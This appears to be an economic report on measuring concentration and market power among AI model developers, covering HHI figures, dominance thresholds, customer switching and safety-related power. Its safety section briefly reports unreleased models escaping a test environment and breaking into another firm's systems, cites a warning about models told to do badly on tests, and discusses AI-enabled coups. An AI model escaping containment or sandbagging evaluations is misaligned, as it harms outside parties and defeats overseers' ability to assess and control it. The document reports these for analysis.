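The change in the index can't be used to assess a merger between firms that don't compete. If a cloud company with no models of its own buys a developer, for example, the index for models doesn't change. The EU's 2008 guidelines for such mergers therefore use the level of the index. Under them, concerns are unlikely if the merged firm has less than 30% of each market and the index is below 2,000. Reed Smith's *Competitiveness, resilience and sustainability at forefront of EU's draft merger guidelines* notes that the Commission had used different thresholds for different types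 of merger. The draft guidelines replaced the 30% threshold with the 25% threshold used for mergers between competitors.

The draft also warned against relying on any of these numbers in fast-changing industries. According to Houthoff's *Unpacking the EU's Draft Revised Merger Guidelines*, the draft accepted that a firm with no market share could still be an important competitor, and proposed looking at research spending, future products, access to data and, in some cases, a high valuation relative to sales. Many AI developers have such valuations. Using them as evidence would let the Commission treat a small developer as an important competitor, but would also make the result depend on investors' optimism.

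### How large a share suggests dominance

To decide whether a firm is dominant, courts look at its market share, how long it has held that share, and how easily others could enter the market. They don't use the HHI for this, because very different markets can have almost the same score. Two equal firms give an HHI of 5,000. One firm with 70% and thirty with 1% each give 4,930, but the firm with 70% is much more likely to be able to ignore its competitors than either of the two equal firms.

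American courts still cite Judge Learned Hand's opinion in a 1945 case against the aluminum producer Alcoa. He thought that 90% of a market was enough for a monopoly, that 60% or 64% was doubtful and that 33% was certainly too little. Later courts have rarely found monopoly power below 50%, and often want considerably more.

The European threshold is lower. In 1991 the EU's Court of Justice ruled, in a case about the chemicals company AKZO, that a 50% market share is enough to presume dominance except in unusual circumstances. The Commission has regarded dominance as unlikely below 40%, though it once found British Airways dominant with a share just under that. German law presumes dominance at 40%.

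If the gateway were a market, Anthropic's 65% share of spending would be enough for the European presumption and would be a borderline case in the United States. Its 30% share of tokens would probably be too low in either jurisdiction. Under the EU's draft merger guidelines, as described in Greenberg Traurig's *European Commission Publishes Draft Revised Merger Guidelines*, the token share would be "material" (25% to just under 40%) and the spending share "very high" (above 50%). Whether share is measured in spending or tokens therefore matters much more than whether European or American law applies.

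### Why published figures for AI models disagree

Published indices for the model industry range from about 490 to more than 5,500:

| HHI | Source | What it counts | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| about 490 | Akimitsu | Models released, by developer | 2025 |
| 1,149 | Akimitsu | OpenRouter use, by developer | July 20, 2026 |
| 2,086 | *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* | Market shares, by developer | First quarter of 2026 |
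| 5,539 | Akimitsu | Models released, by country | January–July 2026 |

The shares on Vercel's gateway give 1,830–2,020 by tokens and at least 4,430 by spending.

OpenRouter and Vercel both count tokens, and both figures are from July, but Vercel's index is at least 60% higher. The largest developer on OpenRouter had 19% of tokens, and no other reached 16%. On Vercel, Anthropic's 29.8% share alone contributes 888 points, over three-quarters of OpenRouter's whole index.

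Akimitsu's method explains at most some of the difference. It squares the shares of named developers but leaves out the remainder, as if that belonged to countless tiny firms, so the result is a lower limit. But a single unnamed firm would need about 26% of OpenRouter's tokens to close the gap, more than the largest developer had. Most of the gap must therefore come from the two gateways' different customers.

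The figure of 490 measures how concentrated model releases are among developers. Akimitsu calculated it from 164 models that the research group Epoch AI recorded for 2025, giving each developer a share based on how many it released. A model with a hundred million users therefore counts the same as one that nobody adopted. The low index shows that many organizations can build such models, which is relevant to future entry, but it gives almost no information about which firms customers depend on.

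The highest figure, 5,539, covers the models released in the first seven months of 2026. Akimitsu calculates it by country instead of developer, treating all American developers as one participant and all Chinese developers as another. The 2025 models would give only about 4,000 on this basis, since 79 of the 164 were Chinese and 68 were American. Grouping by country makes little sense in a price comparison, since DeepSeek and Alibaba compete with each other, but it may be useful for a government worried that another state could cut off access.

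The country figure also rests on just 23 models, and Akimitsu labels it provisional. A split of 16, 6 and 1 between three countries gives exactly 5,539, but moving one model from the first country to the second would lower the index to about 5,200. The usage figures are firmer. In July, Chinese open-weight models had about 66% of OpenRouter's activity and American developers had 33%, which gives an index of about 5,450.

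Akimitsu concludes that models are the least concentrated part of the AI supply chain, and that the debate over competition has focused on the wrong part. There is strong evidence that suppliers further up the chain are very concentrated. But the study measures models by usage on OpenRouter and cloud computing by revenue, so the ranking partly reflects the difference in units. When models are measured by spending on Vercel, their index is higher than the 4,174 that Akimitsu reports for the memory chips used in AI processors.

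*Tiered Super-Moore's Law* reports an index of 2,086 and calls the market "moderately concentrated". The 2010 guidelines used that label for scores between 1,500 and 2,500. But under the 2023 guidelines, which were already in force when the paper appeared in March 2026, a market scoring above 1,800 is highly concentrated, so this one qualifies.

The paper's trend is more informative than its label. OpenAI's share fell from 65% in early 2023 to 34% in early 2026, which reduced its contribution to the index from 4,225 to 1,156. The other developers' combined contribution rose from 333 to 930. The index fell because OpenAI lost share, partly to a few other large developers, and the four largest still had a combined 81%. However, the paper describes three data sources, which cover prices and model characteristics but not market shares. Without knowing what the shares are based on, a reader can't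 tell whether the paper's index of 2,086 conflicts with Akimitsu's 1,149.

None of these figures separates one use from another, which tends to make concentration look lower. Suppose coding and translation are equally large, and one developer has all of coding while another has all of translation. The index is 10,000 for each use but 5,000 for the two combined. With ten such uses, each held by a different developer, the combined index would be 1,000. If shares are measured in the same unit throughout, combining uses cannot raise the index above the average for the separate uses, weighted by their size.

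In OpenRouter's 2025 traffic, translation and programming were both much more concentrated than the total. Vercel's spending shares show a similar pattern, with an index of more than 6,400 for coding agents. A different model developer leads in translation, but that gives programmers little protection from concentration in coding.

Better data would reduce these disagreements but wouldn't end them. Blockchains make every transaction public, so researchers have almost complete records. Yet Liu, Ji and Lin (2026), in *The Same Ledger, Different Verdicts*, found that four reasonable measurement choices could move the HHI for ownership of one digital token from 109 to 2,336. The choices included which holders to count and whether to treat several addresses as one owner. They recommend reporting a range along with the choices behind it. For AI models, that would mean giving at least one figure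 based on tokens and one based on spending, and stating who gets credit for open-weight models that other firms host.

### When one developer owns part of another

The ordinary index treats firms as either independent or merged. Amazon and Google fit neither category in relation to Anthropic, because they own part of the company and also sell competing models. If Google loses a customer to Claude, it still earns part of the profit through its stake, so it has slightly less reason to keep its own price low.

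Cournot's model can take account of this. Let firm A receive a fraction β of firm B's profit without having any say in B's decisions. When A produces more and the price falls, A now also minds β of the loss to B. A's margin rises from s_A/ε to (s_A + βs_B)/ε, while B behaves as before. Averaging the margins as before adds one term to the index:

adjusted HHI = HHI + β × s_A × s_B.

Economists use the modified HHI to account for partial ownership between competitors. If Google had a 15% stake in Anthropic and no influence over it, the adjustment would add 0.15 × 10.7 × 29.8, or 48 points, based on Vercel's token shares. A full merger would add 2 × 10.7 × 29.8, or 638 points.

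The result depends heavily on control. If Google could run Anthropic purely in its own interest with the same 15% stake, the added term would be (β + 1/β) × s_A × s_B, or about 2,170 points, more than three times the effect of a merger. The term is so large because Google would bear only 15% of Anthropic's losses from charging too much but would keep all the profit from customers who moved to Gemini. This is an extreme case, since Anthropic's other shareholders would resist and its directors have duties to the company. But it shows that an authority needs to know who makes a developer's decisions as well as who owns its shares.

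The CMA faced this problem when it counted ChatGPT as Microsoft's. If ChatGPT had 65% of visits and Copilot had 4%, treating them as one firm would add 520 points to the index. If Microsoft instead received a quarter of OpenAI's profit but had no influence over it, the adjustment would add only 65. The CMA's finding that Microsoft could materially influence OpenAI's policy means the right figure is above 65, but the formula provides no way to express "material influence" as a number.

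The EU's draft guidelines give more attention to such links. Mondaq's *A New Playbook for EU Merger Control* reports that the guidelines cover non-controlling stakes and investors who own parts of several competitors. Such links can weaken competition by aligning the firms' financial interests or by letting sensitive information pass between them. The modified index is meant to capture only the first of these effects.

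Adjusting the index only for shareholdings also misses commercial ties that work much like a stake. Amazon and Google kept a commission of about 16 cents on each dollar that customers spent on Claude through their clouds in 2025. If Anthropic earned a profit of 40 cents on a dollar of sales, a 15% stake would entitle Google to 6 cents. The commission could therefore do more than the stake to weaken Google's incentive to compete for those customers, even after Google pays the costs of running its marketplace.

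## Checking whether rivals restrain the leader

A developer with 65% of spending might be free to raise its prices, or it might lose its customers after one poor release, so authorities look at more than its share. The International Competition Network's *Topics on Assessment of Dominance in Digital Markets* (2024), a paper from an association of competition agencies, treats shares as indirect evidence of market power and also examines what keeps rivals from entering or expanding. Economists also check how long leaders keep their lead, and where customers go when a product gets worse or disappears.

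### How long a lead lasts

Schrepel and Auer (2026), in *Special Issue*, observe that digital products change every few months, so a firm's market share today may be a poor predictor of its share next year. The OECD tracks this turnover with a price-quality frontier for language models that customers can buy through an API. A model is on the frontier if no other model is at least as good for less money. Suppose three models score 60, 50 and 45 on a quality index and cost $10, $1 and $2 per million tokens. The first two are on the frontier, but the third isn't, because the second is better and cheaper.

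Over three years, the number of developers on the frontier rose from 2 to 8. They include large technology companies and specialized newcomers, from both the United States and China, and they usually stay on the frontier for only a few months. The OECD's index of quality-adjusted prices fell by nearly 80% between January 2024 and April 2026, roughly halving each year. Demirer and colleagues found a much faster fall, a thousandfold in two years, but they tracked the cheapest model as capable as GPT-4, while the index covers language models more broadly.

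Eight developers on the frontier may not all compete for the same customers. A developer can reach the frontier by offering the cheapest model at a modest level of quality, and normally only one model can be at the top end. In the example above, a customer who needs a score of 60 has one choice, even though two models are on the frontier. The price index is also limited because it measures the price of a token. The OECD warns that AI agents use so many more tokens per task that the effective cost of using AI may be rising.

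Usage data also show rapid turnover. Demirer and colleagues found that the leading model on OpenRouter usually kept its position for only a few months. Anthropic had as much as 50% of tokens in early 2025, Google had just over 40% by the middle of the year, and xAI also led for a time after releasing its coding model in August. The ten most popular models of December 2025 had about 60% of that month's tokens, and none of them had existed in February. Concentration changed much less than which models and developers led, as the largest developer had between 25% and 50% of tokens throughout the year and the second largest had between 15% and 30%.

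Turnover among leaders limits the harm each one can do more than it limits their prices. A developer that expects to be overtaken in six months may keep its price low to hold on to customers, or it may charge as much as it can while it leads. If it overcharges by 20% for six months, customers lose a tenth of what they would lose if the overcharge lasted five years at the same level of sales.

Turnover is much lower when measured by spending. In Vercel's *AI Gateway Production Index — August 2026* (2026), Anthropic keeps its large share of spending while the ranking by tokens changes. *Dynamic competition and antitrust*, a study of large technology firms' research spending, describes a dispute over how to interpret steady shares. One school considers a market dynamically competitive only if its leaders tend to lose share over time. The other holds that shares can stay stable, or even rise,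 in markets where firms race to innovate.

Both views could fit Anthropic. It may have kept its share because customers can't easily leave, or because it kept releasing better models and would have lost customers otherwise. Research spending is a poor way to tell these explanations apart, since nearly every leading developer spends heavily on research, whatever its position. It would be more useful to know whether customers would leave if Anthropic's models stopped improving.

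### What could end the turnover

The OECD does not treat its frontier as proof that the market will stay open. Developers need chips, cloud computing, data and skilled staff, and a few companies control much of the supply. In 2023 Nvidia had 90% of the market for GPUs, the chips that run most AI models, and three companies had 74% of the global cloud market. If these suppliers favored their own models or their partners', new developers could stop reaching the frontier even if nothing changed in the market for models.

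The OECD also warns about selective access to the best models, citing Anthropic's decision to release its Mythos models only to chosen companies. Anthropic gave cybersecurity as its reason, but the OECD says such arrangements can give the chosen companies an undue advantage over their competitors. A software firm with access to a stronger model than its rivals may outcompete them without having done anything better itself.

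Selective access also weakens the frontier as a measure. The frontier includes only models with a price that ordinary customers can pay, so it probably omits a model that only fifty companies may use. The market could then look highly contested even if one developer had built a model far ahead of the rest. The count of eight therefore describes competition only among models on general sale.

### A dashboard and its weights

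Aoki, an economist at Hitotsubashi University and the Japan Fair Trade Commission, wants authorities to track the conditions for competition along with its results. Aoki's dashboard builds on the traditional markup, the gap between price and cost, and adds measures of how the market changes. It addresses two concerns, whether newcomers can challenge the leaders and whether the leaders can shut them out. For general-purpose models, evidence for the six indices might look like this:

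| Index | Question | Evidence on AI models |
|---|---|---|
| Market power | Can the leader charge well above cost? | Anthropic's tokens cost 4.4 times as much as other developers' on Vercel's gateway, but the costs are private |
| Entry and scaling | Do newcomers arrive and grow? | The OECD counted 47 developers in April 2026, up from 9 in January 2024 |
| Innovation | Do products improve? | Prices adjusted for quality fell by nearly 80% in 27 months |
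| Market mobility | Do firms change places? | Three developers took turns leading OpenRouter in 2025, but Anthropic kept its lead in spending on Vercel |
| Switching | Can customers leave? | A gateway customer changes one line of code, but most Azure customers with several models relied on one |
| Access to strategic inputs | Can rivals get chips, data and staff? | Nvidia had 90% of the GPU market in 2023 |

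As long as nobody combines the dashboard's indices into a single score, good results on one can't conceal bad results on another. But an authority eventually has to decide whether to act, and its decision may depend on how it weights the indices. Suppose it scores each index from 0 (no concern) to 10 (serious concern), and gives market power 6, entry 2, innovation 1, mobility 4, switching 3 and inputs 9. With equal weights, the average is 4.2. If access to inputs gets half the weight and the other indices share the rest equally, the average rises to 6.1. If innovation gets half instead, it falls to 2.9. An authority that acts on scores above 5 would intervene only if it gave inputs half the weight.

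There isn't yet enough experience to set the weights on the dashboard's six indices, because no one has seen a market for AI models develop from start to finish. Some of the indices also shouldn't be averaged. Easy switching doesn't protect customers if no rival can get enough chips to serve them, so a good score for switching shouldn't offset a bad one for inputs. The dashboard is more useful as a list of evidence to collect than as a pass-or-fail test for a firm. Switching is the index most directly relevant to whether rivals restrain the leader today.

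### Measuring second choices

The diversion ratio measures how closely two products compete. It is the fraction of one product's lost sales that goes to a given rival. Suppose a developer, Elm, raises the price of its model and loses 100 million tokens of use a day. If 30 million of those tokens move to a model from a rival developer, Fir, the diversion ratio from Elm to Fir is 30%. The other 70 million may move to other developers or to a cheaper Elm model, or may no longer be used because customers stop doing the work.

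In a merger, this ratio helps show whether the merged firm would want to raise prices. When Elm and Fir are separate, Elm loses its profit on every customer who leaves. If they merge, the new firm still earns Fir's profit on 30% of the lost use, so raising Elm's price costs it less. A merger may also reduce Elm's costs, which gives it a reason to charge less. Upward pricing pressure, a measure that the economists Joseph Farrell and Carl Shapiro proposed in 2010, compares the two effects:

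pricing pressure on Elm = D × (P − C) − E × K.

D is the diversion ratio from Elm to Fir, P is Fir's price, and C is Fir's cost of serving one more unit. K is Elm's cost of serving one more unit, and E is the fraction by which the merger should reduce K. If Fir charges $10 per million tokens and its cost is $4, it earns $6 on each extra unit. With a diversion ratio of 30%, the first term is $1.80. If Elm's cost is $5 and the merger cuts it by 10%, the second term is $0.50. The pressure is therefore $1.30, and because it is positive, the merged firm has a reason to raise Elm's price. The pressure would disappear if the diversion ratio were 8.3% or less. The size of the price increase also depends on how quickly further customers would leave as the price rose, so the $1.30 is not a forecast of it. The authority then repeats the calculation for Fir's price.

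Tokens from different AI models may not substitute one for one. If Fir's model needs half as many tokens as Elm's for the same task, customers who move 30 million tokens of use from Elm to Fir will use only 15 million there. The first term then falls to $0.90 and the pressure falls to $0.40.

A diversion ratio doesn't show whether a single firm is powerful unless the authority also knows how many customers would leave. If a 10% price increase drives away only one customer in a hundred, the leader has considerable power even if every departing customer goes to the same rival. When a developer sells several models, the authority should count the losses to the whole firm, because customers who move from one of its models to another don't restrain it much.

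Data on where departing customers go are scarce, so analysts sometimes assume that these customers split among rivals in proportion to the rivals' shares. Under that assumption, Vercel's July token shares imply that DeepSeek would get 36% of the use that Anthropic lost and OpenAI would get 18%. The June spending shares would raise OpenAI's figure to about 41%. But Vercel believes that DeepSeek's models and Anthropic's Opus were never competing for the same work. If so, the 36% is far too high, and the assumption fails in the kind of market where shares are least informative.

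In a student paper from New York University, *Substitution Across LLM API Products in the OpenRouter Market*, Lisk (2026) tested whether customers spread out in this way. Prices of individual models hardly ever changed, so Lisk combined each developer's models into flagship, balanced and value products, whose average prices moved more. The data cover 20 of these products on OpenRouter between August 2025 and February 2026. When the price of one product rose by 10%, use of another product in the same category (open-weight or closed) rose by an average of 1.3%, while use of a product in the other category rose by less than 0.1%. Substitution was about 15 times as strong within the categories as between them, with a 95% confidence interval from 10 to 49.

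These figures can be roughly converted into diversion ratios. When a product's price rose by 10%, its use fell by an average of 7.8%. If all products were equally large, about a sixth of the lost use (1.3/7.8) would go to each rival in the same category, and only about 1% to each rival in the other. On that evidence, open-weight competitors do little to restrain the prices of closed models.

The result depends on several choices. Lisk decided in advance to divide products into open-weight and closed, so a division by capability or use might explain the data equally well. A group's average price falls when customers move to a cheaper model within it, even if no price has changed. The 7.8% relies on an assumption about how much demand lies outside OpenRouter. Under another assumption Lisk tried, it would be 11%, though the contrast between the groups barely changed.

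The period covered may matter more than any of these choices. The data end in February 2026, before Z.ai released GLM 5.2 and Moonshot released Kimi K3. Vercel describes these as the first open-weight models to take over a meaningful share of work from closed models. It calls the demand for Kimi K3 new rather than diverted, because use of Moonshot's older models fell only slightly. The small drop shows that little of the demand came from those older models, but customers could still have switched from Anthropic or OpenAI.

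### Kaplow's case against defining markets

Authorities can calculate pricing pressure without defining a market. Kaplow (2010), in *Why (Ever) Define Markets?*, argues that competition law should go further and abandon market definition entirely. He accepts that market share can help reveal a firm's power when every seller offers an identical product, but he sees a problem with using it once an authority widens the market to include imperfect substitutes.

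In Cournot's model, a firm's margin is its market share divided by the elasticity of demand for the market. Suppose a chatbot has 60% of a market with an elasticity of 3, which gives a margin of 20%. The authority then adds search engines to the market, and the chatbot's share falls to 20%. The firm, its customers and its rivals haven't changed, so its power hasn't either. But demand for the wider market is less elastic, because people have fewer alternatives outside it. If the elasticity is now 1, the margin is still 20%. An authority that used the new share with the old elasticity would calculate a margin of 7%. To correct the mistake, it would have to undo the effect of widening the market.

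Kaplow's second objection is that a market share is meaningless without a standard market to compare it with. A firm with a 40% share may have great power in one market and none in another, yet the same legal thresholds apply in both.

Kaplow's main objection is that the method is circular. Suppose the evidence suggests that a developer can keep its price 12% above the competitive level, and the authority can define the market narrowly or broadly. The developer's share would normally suggest a figure of 25% in the narrow market and 5% in the broad one. The authority can tell that the broad market is the better choice only because it already has the 12% estimate, which is closer to 5% than to 25%. If it then relies on the developer's share in the broad market, it replaces that estimate with a less accurate one.

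One reply is that the hypothetical monopolist test applies to a group of products, not to the leading firm. An authority doesn't need to know how much power any one developer has to find that most customers who leave one coding model switch to another. This answers part of the objection, but many groups can pass the test, from coding models to all AI models. The authority still has to choose a group before it calculates a share, and Kaplow's argument applies to that choice.

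Defenders of market definition also reply that, in practice, authorities seldom have an estimate as precise as the 12%. They have internal documents, statements from a few customers and some imperfect sales data. Hovenkamp considers the margin between price and cost a technically better measure than market share, but hard to apply to digital products. The cost of serving one more customer may be close to zero, and there is no workable way to include the cost of developing a product that keeps changing. The cost of training an AI model causes the same difficulty. When an authority has no reliable direct estimate, a rough market share may improve its guess.

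The law is another obstacle to Kaplow's proposal. In a 2018 case about American Express, the US Supreme Court held that judges could not assess agreements between a company and its customers without first defining a market. Thresholds also help companies predict whether a deal is likely to raise antitrust concerns, which an open-ended inquiry into market power would not. In the abstract of a later article, *Market Definition Alchemy*, Kaplow maintains that his critics' replies fail.

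Kaplow's argument is logically sound, and the practical replies to it are weaker for AI models than for most products. Those replies assume that a share is easier to measure than market power, which may not be true for AI models because the share depends heavily on the unit, the gateway and the treatment of free models. An authority that has good evidence about switching should rely on it directly and define a market only because the law requires one. Without that evidence, it can't choose between a market definition that gives a share of 20% and one that gives 60%, so calculating the share adds little.

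### What happened when Claude Fable 5 disappeared

In June 2026 the US government accidentally created something close to an experiment on customer switching. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, its most capable model on general sale, on June 9. Three days later the government banned access by foreign nationals, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) explains that, to comply, the company had to disable the model for every customer, while its other models stayed available except Mythos 5, which the order also covered. *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department lifted the controls at the end of the month and that access began to return on July 1.

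Such events are useful because closed models rarely change price. This withdrawal was also not a response to weak demand. Vercel's *AI Gateway Production Index — July 2026* (2026) reports that Fable 5 received, in its first four days, 22 requests for every 100 sent to Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's main alternative. When Fable 5 was withdrawn, all of those customers needed a second choice.

The most detailed public account of where they went is *Quantitative Analysis* (2026), a blog post that uses OpenRouter's weekly token counts. It concludes that Z.ai, the Chinese developer of GLM 5.2, took most of what Anthropic lost:

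| Share of OpenRouter's tokens | June 2–8 | June 9–15 | June 16–22 | June 23–29 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 19.1% | 20.7% | 17.7% | 17.6% |
| Z.ai | 0% | 0% | 4.7% | 6.7% |
| OpenAI | 3.4% | 2.9% | 4.3% | 4.5% |
| MiniMax | 12.0% | 15.6% | 11.6% | 11.3% |

The figures don't support that conclusion. Z.ai released GLM 5.2 on June 16, four days after the withdrawal, at a small fraction of Fable 5's price, so it would probably have gained many users that month even without the withdrawal. Its gain was also more than twice Anthropic's loss, so much of it must have come from elsewhere. Z.ai also started with nearly 2% of the total, not zero. The post's daily figures show an older Z.ai model processing about 63 billion tokens a day in early June.

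MiniMax's share fell by 4.3 percentage points between the second week and the fourth, more than Anthropic's 3.1, although nobody had withdrawn a MiniMax model. A drop of three points in two weeks is therefore within the range of ordinary movement on OpenRouter. Anthropic processed 5.6 trillion tokens in the last week of June, up from about 4.6 trillion in the week before Fable 5 came out. Its share fell over that period because OpenRouter's total traffic grew faster.

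According to Vercel's figures, daily use of Fable 5 returned almost exactly to its pre-ban level when the model came back, but nine in ten of the teams using it in July had never used it before. Most of the original customers may have found a rival they preferred, though the figures don't establish this.

The fraction of July's Fable 5 users who were new doesn't show how many of June's teams came back. Suppose 100 teams tried the model during its four days in June. If all 100 came back in July and 1,000 teams used it that month, nine in ten July users would be new. If only 100 teams used it in July, the same fraction would mean that just 10 of the original teams had come back. To show how many returned, Vercel would have to report the fraction of June's teams that used the model again.

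Daily volume returned to the same level even though new teams had started using the model, so some of the original teams must have left or used it less, unless the new teams used it very little. But use in the first days after a launch includes a lot of testing, so a team could have cut back because it had finished its tests rather than because it chose a competitor.

By July, OpenAI had GPT-5.6 Sol, which Willison (2026) considers to be in the same class as Fable 5. He also reports that Anthropic let subscribers spend only half of their weekly allowance on Fable 5. *Cracks in the AI Thesis*, an analysis by the business payments company Ramp, found that Fable 5 accounted for 11.4% of Ramp customers' spending on Anthropic's models in the month after its return. GPT-5.6 Sol, at about half the price, accounted for 23% of their spending on OpenAI's models. Fable 5's share of spending on Anthropic's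 models was about a fifth on Vercel's gateway, so the businesses in Ramp's data were more reluctant to pay for it than Vercel's users were.

That reluctance suggests that Fable 5 had limited power over price, but the restraint may have come from Anthropic's own cheaper models. Fortune (2026) reports that Fable 5 costs $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, and that Anthropic describes its cheaper Claude Opus 5 as coming close to it. Earlier versions of Claude Sonnet also took users mainly from older Sonnets when they appeared. If most people who give up Fable 5 move to Opus, Anthropic loses some revenue but keeps the customers, so a high price for Fable 5 costs it much less than the number of users leaving it would suggest.

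A gateway could measure this from its own records by comparing how model use changed after the ban among teams that had used Fable 5 and similar teams that had never tried it. Suppose the first group had been using 100 million Fable tokens a day. If its daily use of other Claude models rose by 70 million tokens relative to the comparison group, and its use of rivals' models rose by 20 million on the same basis, then Anthropic recaptured 70% of the lost use and competitors took 20%. The teams postponed or abandoned the remaining 10%. Vercel has not published such a comparison.

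Even these figures would show how customers respond to a withdrawal, not to a price increase. When a model disappears, all its users have to choose again, including those who would have paid twice as much. A 5% price increase drives away only the customers who were already close to leaving, and a cheap open-weight model may be good enough for them. Customers who expect a ban to end in a few weeks may also wait instead of switching, while a lasting price increase gives them a reason to rebuild their software around a competitor. Competitors could therefore take more than 20% of the use that Anthropic would lose by raising its price.

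## Deciding which power to measure when the concern is safety

Evidence about which developers customers choose can show whether a developer is able to overcharge them. Such evidence can miss safety risks, because a dangerous model may harm people who were never customers and may never have been sold. Choosing a measure for safety therefore means identifying the harm first, then working out what someone would need to observe to anticipate it.

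### Three ways to do harm

The most direct harm comes from someone who can do something with AI that nobody else can match or defend against. Alder, the hypothetical developer whose unreleased model finds flaws in hospital software, is in this position. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, study an extreme version, in which a few people use AI that outperforms the best human experts to take over a country. They have no past cases to test their argument on, but it identifies four quantities that would matter for lesser abuses too:

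- how many projects are developing AI at the frontier
- how far ahead the leading project is
- how much stronger its internal models are than the ones it has released
- how many people inside it can use those models without restrictions

Other projects matter because people with similar models could detect or resist an abuse. If one project is far ahead, nobody outside it has the expertise to audit its models. The faster progress is, the larger the gap in capability that a lead of a few months represents. Davidson estimates a 40% chance that, in the four months after AI takes over all AI research, better software alone would bring as much progress as three years at recent rates. A four-month lead would then be as large as a three-year lead at recent rates.

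The same arithmetic applies to the delay before release. Anthropic developed Claude 3.5 Sonnet between January and March 2024 and released it in June. If progress were nine times faster, a three-month delay would put the public behind by more than two years of progress at the current pace. Access inside the company could also narrow. Researchers now need the best models to do their work, but if AI replaces them, only a handful of executives might still have access.

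Someone who controls a model can also do harm by withholding it. The American order of June 2026 against Fable 5 and Mythos 5 cut off Europe, including ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. The Next Web's *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban* (2026) reports that the EU had to negotiate with the White House rather than with Anthropic. The damage from a cutoff depends on what the next-best model can do. A country that loses the only model able to find flaws in its power grid is exposed to any attacker who still has that model, whereas losing the best model for writing advertisements would do very little harm.

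According to Brookings' *The Trump administration’s embargo on Anthropic’s latest models*, some 46 countries are funding about 135 national AI projects, largely because they distrust American technology, companies and government. These projects make a country less dependent on foreign suppliers for ordinary work, but they help less when it needs a capability that only the leading developers have.

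The remaining kind of harm requires no bad intent. If thousands of organizations build on one model, an outage, a bad update or a hidden flaw affects them all at once. Suppose 100 hospitals use AI to sort emergency patients, and each model has a 1% chance of failing on a given day. On average, the AI fails at one hospital a day, whether the hospitals share one model or use 100 unrelated ones. But if they share one, there is a 1% chance each day that it fails at all 100, and no neighboring hospital can take over.

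One number probably can't measure both dangers, because different firms may pose them. A developer with a secret model and no customers could act alone, but its collapse would disrupt nobody. The maker of a popular model two years behind the frontier could cause a national outage even if it had no capability that others lack.

### What a measure has to detect

A measure of the power to act alone has to count unreleased models and developers' use of their own models. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026), a study of relationships between AI companies, quotes press reports of a July 2026 case in which unreleased OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, the model-sharing site. OpenAI didn't intend this, but the incident shows that a model with no customers can do damage outside the company that built it.

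Price is irrelevant to this kind of power. Alder pays nothing to use its own model, and a refusal to sell has no price. A model is also no less useful to a criminal when its price falls.

The measure should also track control rather than ownership, because the person who can misuse a model or switch it off may own none of it. The US government didn't need shares in Anthropic to suspend Fable 5, whereas an investor with 15% of the company and no say in its decisions could not have. Several parties can have control at once. A developer can withdraw its model, a host can stop running it, and a government can order either to act. Once other people have copies of an open-weight model, its developer can no longer withhold it.

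The measure also has to capture any lead over rivals. Alder's model would be of little use for blackmail if every supplier of hospital software had a similar model and had already fixed the flaws. A score for Alder's model alone would not change when those suppliers caught up.

Finally, outsiders must be able to check the result. Davidson and colleagues warn that a project's leaders could hide how good their models are, or even instruct a model to do badly on tests. When they wrote in April 2025, developers did not have to publish what their internal models could do. Outsiders have the most trouble verifying facts about unreleased models, so it is hard to satisfy every requirement at once.

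Some requirements apply only to certain harms. For example, someone measuring how far a failure would spread can mostly ignore unreleased models, because no outside organization depends on them.

### Why revenue share and the HHI fall short

| Requirement | Revenue share | HHI |
|---|---|---|
| Counts unreleased models and internal use | No, because they earn nothing | No, if it uses sales |
| Doesn't depend on price | No | Only if it uses tokens or users |
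| Follows control | No, it credits the seller even if a government can stop the sale | No, though adjusted versions allow for partial stakes |
| Registers a lead over rivals | No | No, four equal firms score 2,500 whatever their models can do |
| Outsiders can check it | Mostly, if the firms publish audited accounts | Only if enough firms publish their shares |

Both measures can also move in the wrong direction. Suppose a developer has 40% of a market and three rivals have 20% each, which gives an HHI of 2,800. The leader earns half of its revenue from its strongest model. It stops selling that model and keeps it for its own use, and that model's customers divide equally among the rivals. The leader's share falls to 20%, each rival's rises to 26.7%, and the HHI drops to about 2,530. These figures indicate a weaker leader and a more competitive market, even though the leader now has a capability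 that nobody else can use at any price.

Revenue is a somewhat better guide to how far a failure would spread, because a developer with many paying customers usually has many organizations relying on it. But a customer's spending can be a poor measure of how much it depends on the model. An advertising agency that spends $50,000 a month on tokens might barely notice a day without them, while a hospital that spends $500 could have to turn patients away.

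### Mapping who depends on whom

Dependence is a better measure of how failures spread. Researchers usually represent it as a network, with a link from each supplier to each organization it supplies. The links can form chains. For example, ByteDance has used OpenAI's models through a license from Microsoft's Azure cloud, so a failure at OpenAI or Microsoft could have reached it.

Cen and colleagues built such a network from public documents. They started with 36 large model providers and searched Google for news of their deals, one month at a time, from November 2022 to October 2026. They then used a language model to extract who supplied, funded or worked with whom from more than 13,000 documents. After they dropped organizations that seldom appeared, the network had 4,520 organizations and about 37,500 links. When they checked 50 of the extracted relationships by hand, 45 were right in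 every detail, one had the wrong status, and they could no longer check the sources for the other four. Missing relationships are a bigger problem than extraction errors, since companies keep many contracts private.

Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Nvidia and Anthropic had the most links as suppliers or buyers of goods and services. Google had 80% more direct links of this kind than Anthropic (426 against 236), but only 10% more organizations within two steps downstream (1,019 against 924). In a network this dense, almost every large supplier reaches almost every other organization, so counting indirect links does little to show which supplier's failure would do the most harm.

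The study also calculates an HHI from the links. On the usual scale of 10,000, the model part of the network scores 360, equivalent to about 28 equal-sized firms, and chips and other computing hardware score 540. These figures are far below the 1,149 that Akimitsu found for models on OpenRouter, but they measure something different, because a firm's share here is its fraction of all recorded relationships. A hospital that sends every patient record through a model therefore counts for as much as a retailer trying out a chatbot. Cen and colleagues expect that weighting firms by revenue would probably give higher figures.

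Two features of the method make the index even harder to interpret. First, it counts a relationship again in every month that a document mentions it. Microsoft's investment in OpenAI appears in all 48 months, while a contract that the press covered once appears once, so the index partly measures publicity. Second, the method seems to credit each link to both the supplier and the customer. If it does, a sole supplier of 1,000 customers would receive only half of the total credit, and the index would be about 2,500 instead of 10,000.

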